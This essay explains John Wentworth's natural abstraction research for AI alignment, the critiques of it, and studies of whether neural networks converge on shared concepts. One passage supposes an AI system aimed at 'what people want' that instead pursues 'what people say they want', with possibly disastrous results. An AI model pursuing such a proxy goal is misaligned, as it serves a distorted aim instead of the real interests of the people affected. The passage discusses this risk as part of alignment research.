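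The main obstacle is computation. The obvious way to find what one part of a wooden chair reveals about another is to list the probability of every combination of states of the little patches of wood. With 100 patches and ten states each, the list has 10^100 entries. Wentworth first tried linear approximations, which didn't work out. The telephone theorem then excited him because it suggested searching for quantities that are equal in two parts of a system. Solving the equations to find them can be hard, but it is much easier than adding up all those probabilities. Chan, Lang and Jenner thought he was reading too much into the theorem, and by early 2023 he still had no working thermometer.

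### Bacteria, markets and selection theorems

Wentworth came to abstraction through a question about agents. Biologists say that *E. coli* gathers information and makes decisions, but their detailed models of it are just equations for chemical reactions. If somebody drops a sugar cube into a tray of the bacteria, they all soon gather around it. Each cell is so small that its measurements of the sugar are very noisy, so it tracks the level over time. It keeps swimming while the level rises, and when the level falls it stops, tumbles and sets off in a random direction. The cell seems to have a goal and a simple model of its surroundings. Wentworth wants a method for working out that goal and model from the chemical equations.

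Wentworth learned from financial markets that the standard mathematics of agents also needed work. According to the coherence theorems, a system that nobody can exploit through a series of trades must act as if it maximises the expected value of a utility function, which gives each outcome a score. Markets are extremely hard to exploit, so they should have a utility function, but Wentworth eventually found an economic result showing that even an ideal market may not have one.

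He gave Filan an example with two stocks. The traders in a market together hold 100 shares each of Apple and Google, and later they hold 150 of each. Depending on the trades in between, they might then exchange the stocks one for one, or they might want two shares of one for each share of the other. The exchange rate depends on who got rich along the way, because traders who love Apple push up its price if they end up with more of the money. A utility function that scored only the total holdings would give the same rate either way. The theorems had assumed that preferences don't depend on history.

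Wentworth's selection theorems are meant to describe what selection produces, in the form "a system under selection pressure X will develop property Y". The theorem that matters most for alignment would show that selection leads minds to organise themselves around natural abstractions.

Good performance alone doesn't imply that a system uses natural abstractions. A system could encrypt its inputs and decrypt its outputs, performing perfectly while its insides looked like noise. Wentworth expects that selection also favours strategies that keep working when the data or the system's own settings change a little, and that these strategies use natural abstractions. That is plausible, but Chan, Lang and Jenner found no selection theorem that implied any form of convergence.

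### The critique by Chan, Lang and Jenner

All three critics thought abstraction was important for alignment and were glad somebody was working on it, but they were less impressed with the progress. In April, September and December 2021, Wentworth had seemed optimistic about running experiments soon. Almost two years after he announced the project, there had been no major test, although he considered the hypothesis mainly an empirical claim. The delay didn't worry Wentworth much, but it worried the critics, with good reason, since he had started developing the theory in order to test the hypothesis.

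They also doubted that alignment researchers need a theory of abstraction before they can define things like agency. Probability theory rests on a more basic subject called measure theory, but people can do a lot of useful probability without it. When Filan had earlier asked a similar question, Wentworth agreed that physicists had defined force and pressure without any theory of concepts, and that agency might be similar. But nobody seemed to be making quick progress towards defining it. Even Claude Shannon, a once-or-twice-a-century genius, had spent ten years on information theory, and Wentworth wanted a faster method. He said his work on abstraction was already helping him understand agency, a claim that is hard for others to check.

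The critics complained that Wentworth relied on intuition and examples where he should have made exact claims. For example, he left the difficult limits in his work on redundancy unresolved, hoping that "a mathematician comes along to clean it up later". Dividing the labour this way is reasonable if a mathematician does take up the work, but nobody formalised the telephone theorem for about a year and a half, until the critics did it themselves. Wentworth and Lorell's recent work is much more exact, which probably made it easier for Gillen and Harwood to find the mistake in 2025.

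Chan, Lang and Jenner raised two theoretical problems that the newer work hasn't resolved. One is that information theory doesn't measure how hard a translation is to compute. For example, cryptographers use functions that are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. A number and its scrambled version contain the same information, but someone with only the scrambled version can't use that information. The theorem about Alice and Bob shows that each natural latent determines the other, but it doesn't show that anyone could compute one from the other in a reasonable time, which engineers would have to do to use an AI's concepts.

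The other problem is choosing the variables. Suppose two particles are always on the same side of a line. If a physicist records their two positions, she can tell from either one which side the other particle is on, so that information is redundant. But if she instead records the particles' midpoint and the distance between them, the redundancy can disappear. Physicists use both descriptions, and nobody has a general rule for choosing the right one.

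One of the three authors later wrote that he stood by the critique, although when he and Wentworth discussed it, they seemed to disagree less than he had expected. He still found Wentworth's writing "wildly more optimistic" than his own view. He also thought interest in natural abstractions had declined, partly because Wentworth was writing less about them and no longer mentored newcomers at MATS.

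### Random variables and real models

In the comments on *Trying to understand John Wentworth's research agenda*, a reader called Domenic complained that Wentworth promises useful concepts in his essays but that his results are all about random variables and causal diagrams. Other researchers had already located concepts such as "truth-telling" and "Arabic" inside language models. Domenic wanted some sign that Wentworth's mathematics could help find such concepts in a model like GPT-2.

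Another commenter, Max H, gave a hypothetical example of what success might look like. A language model that plays chess must represent the board, probably in a complicated way spread over many of its internal values. An ordinary chess program stores the board as a simple grid of numbers. If the theorems apply, there should be a map between the two representations, so a researcher could read the board position from the model's internal values and use the ordinary program to predict the model's next move. This would be a good test of the theorems.

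Wentworth's own examples in the dialogue are more everyday than gases and dice. Someone who inspects a few 2009 Toyota Corollas can estimate many properties of all the others, so those properties are redundant in the required sense. But his interviewer, Habryka, pointed out that a system might have no suitable latent variable and could instead look up each prediction in an enormous table. Wentworth said that was "exactly right", and his argument that real minds are different is still informal. Domenic's complaint was fair, because the theorems cover what follows once researchers have found a natural latent in a model and are little help in finding it.

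### Whether abstractions depend on goals

Martín Soto put a more basic objection to Wentworth, that an abstraction's usefulness depends on the observer's goals. Temperature is a fine summary of the air for someone who wants to heat a room, but it seems a poor one for someone who cares only about where a particular molecule is.

The usual answer is that the molecule soon becomes as unpredictable as the balls in the sealed box, so even someone who cares about that molecule has to rely on summaries such as temperature. Wentworth extended this argument from prediction to action in his interview with Filan. He argued that most agents worth worrying about want to affect things far away, and can do so only through information that persists over that distance. They should therefore care about the same abstractions even if their goals are quite different.

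This works best over very long distances, but most human concepts apply at shorter ones. Chan, Lang and Jenner point out that the speed of a gear matters to someone a few feet away, but noise destroys information about it long before it could matter in another galaxy. At intermediate distances much information survives, and observers have some choice about what to keep.

The hypothesis can allow for some of that choice. One observer might track a gear's speed and another its temperature, as long as both choose from the same limited set of concepts and could learn the others when needed. A person who has never seen snow, for example, can learn the concept almost immediately. The hypothesis would be in trouble if observers' goals changed the concepts themselves. Some observer might find it useful to track a mixture of speed and temperature, and the proportions could vary continuously, giving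 endless slightly different concepts. Wentworth expects minds to avoid such mixtures, but in 2023 none of his theorems ruled them out. The alignment researcher Charlie Steiner has also speculated that there may be too many similar abstractions for them to be much use. If so, an AI aimed at "what people want" could end up with something close to it, such as "what people say they want", and the difference might be disastrous.

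### Do AI models learn the same concepts?

Other researchers have compared real networks directly. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, that networks represent things more and more alike as they grow and improve, even if one learns from pictures and another from text. Much of the recent work tests this hypothesis. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that similarity between models correlates strongly with their performance, but that researchers don't agree on what the models are converging to.

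Two networks may store the same information in different neurons, so comparing them neuron by neuron wouldn't work. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes the usual alternative, which is to give both models the same inputs and check whether they place the same ones close together. A common score is centred kernel alignment, or CKA. Let Kᵢⱼ be how similarly the first model represents inputs i and j, and let Lᵢⱼ be the same for the second model. After centring both tables around zero,

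CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

where the sums run over all pairs of inputs. A score of 1 means that the two models have the same pattern of similarities, up to scale, and 0 means that their patterns are unrelated.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) used this score on language models with between 1.5 billion and 72 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The trained models scored 0.612, while untrained control models with random parameters scored 0.864. The paper concludes that much of the similarity comes from the models' shared design and that training makes them less alike.

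The control shows that a raw similarity score is poor evidence of shared concepts, but not that trained models lack them. Untrained networks might score highly because they change their inputs so little that the original similarities between sentences remain. Trained models change their inputs much more, so their score of 0.612 could still reflect something they have all learned.

The same paper found that models with similar representations may still reason differently. It compares them to mammals, whose early visual areas all respond to edges but whose systems for planning and movement differ a lot between species. If AI systems are like this, people might find a familiar concept of a tree inside one and still fail to predict how it would act toward trees. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) notes that most tests have used still images and text, and few have looked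 at models that predict the results of actions, as an agent must do to plan.

Shared training data may explain much of the similarity that remains. Language models learn from text written by people, which already divides the world into human concepts. Two models could agree because both copied these concepts from people, whether or not the concepts match natural divisions in the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* attributes the similarity partly to the shared statistics of language and partly to the models' shared design. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) also connects shared representations to learning from similar data.

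The difference between copied and natural concepts may not matter much for present language models, since engineers can use either kind equally easily. It would matter for an AI that learned mostly from its own experience. The best evidence about such a system comes from learners that never read human text. Chan, Lang and Jenner mention that researchers have found human chess concepts in AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself. People invented chess, but they didn't show AlphaZero how to think about it. Flies, pigeons, turtles and macaques all have neurons that respond to edges at particular angles, though an edge is much simpler than a tree.

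A 2023 study by Chughtai, Chan and Nanda found contrary evidence. They trained small networks on problems from group theory, a branch of algebra, and the networks learned different representations in different orders, even when they had the same design and saw the same data in the same order. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) distinguishes weak universality, in which models learn the same procedures but encode them differently, from strong universality, in which the encodings also match. Weak universality might be enough for Wentworth's purposes, but researchers would then need a new translation for each model.

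### Johnson's view of the field

How much the lack of results counts against Wentworth depends partly on how mature the field is. Johnson, commenting as aysja in 2024, thought it was still immature. Someone had suggested that independent thinkers like to propose new frames, or basic ways of looking at a problem, because this brings more status than filling in the details of an existing one. Johnson replied that they might do it because the existing frames are insufficient, which is roughly what Johnson took people to mean by calling AI "pre-paradigmatic". For this reason Johnson was somewhat more sympathetic to posts that offer new frames, but hoped that detailed work would become more useful as understanding improved. Johnson didn't mention Wentworth in the comment, but his search for a definition of abstraction is an attempt at a new frame.

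Johnson saw the same lack of understanding in AI companies' safety policies. In July 2024, criticising Anthropic's proposed changes to a California AI safety bill, Johnson called the company's scaling policy "primarily a reflection of our ignorance" about what it was building. Johnson expected governments to set poor standards too, but still preferred that they start enforcing some. The details of the 2024 criticism are out of date, since Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July 2026. According to the LessWrong post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Johnson also objected to the newer policy, arguing that if Anthropic doesn't trust itself to measure the abilities that might trigger a pause, its experiment in governing itself has failed.
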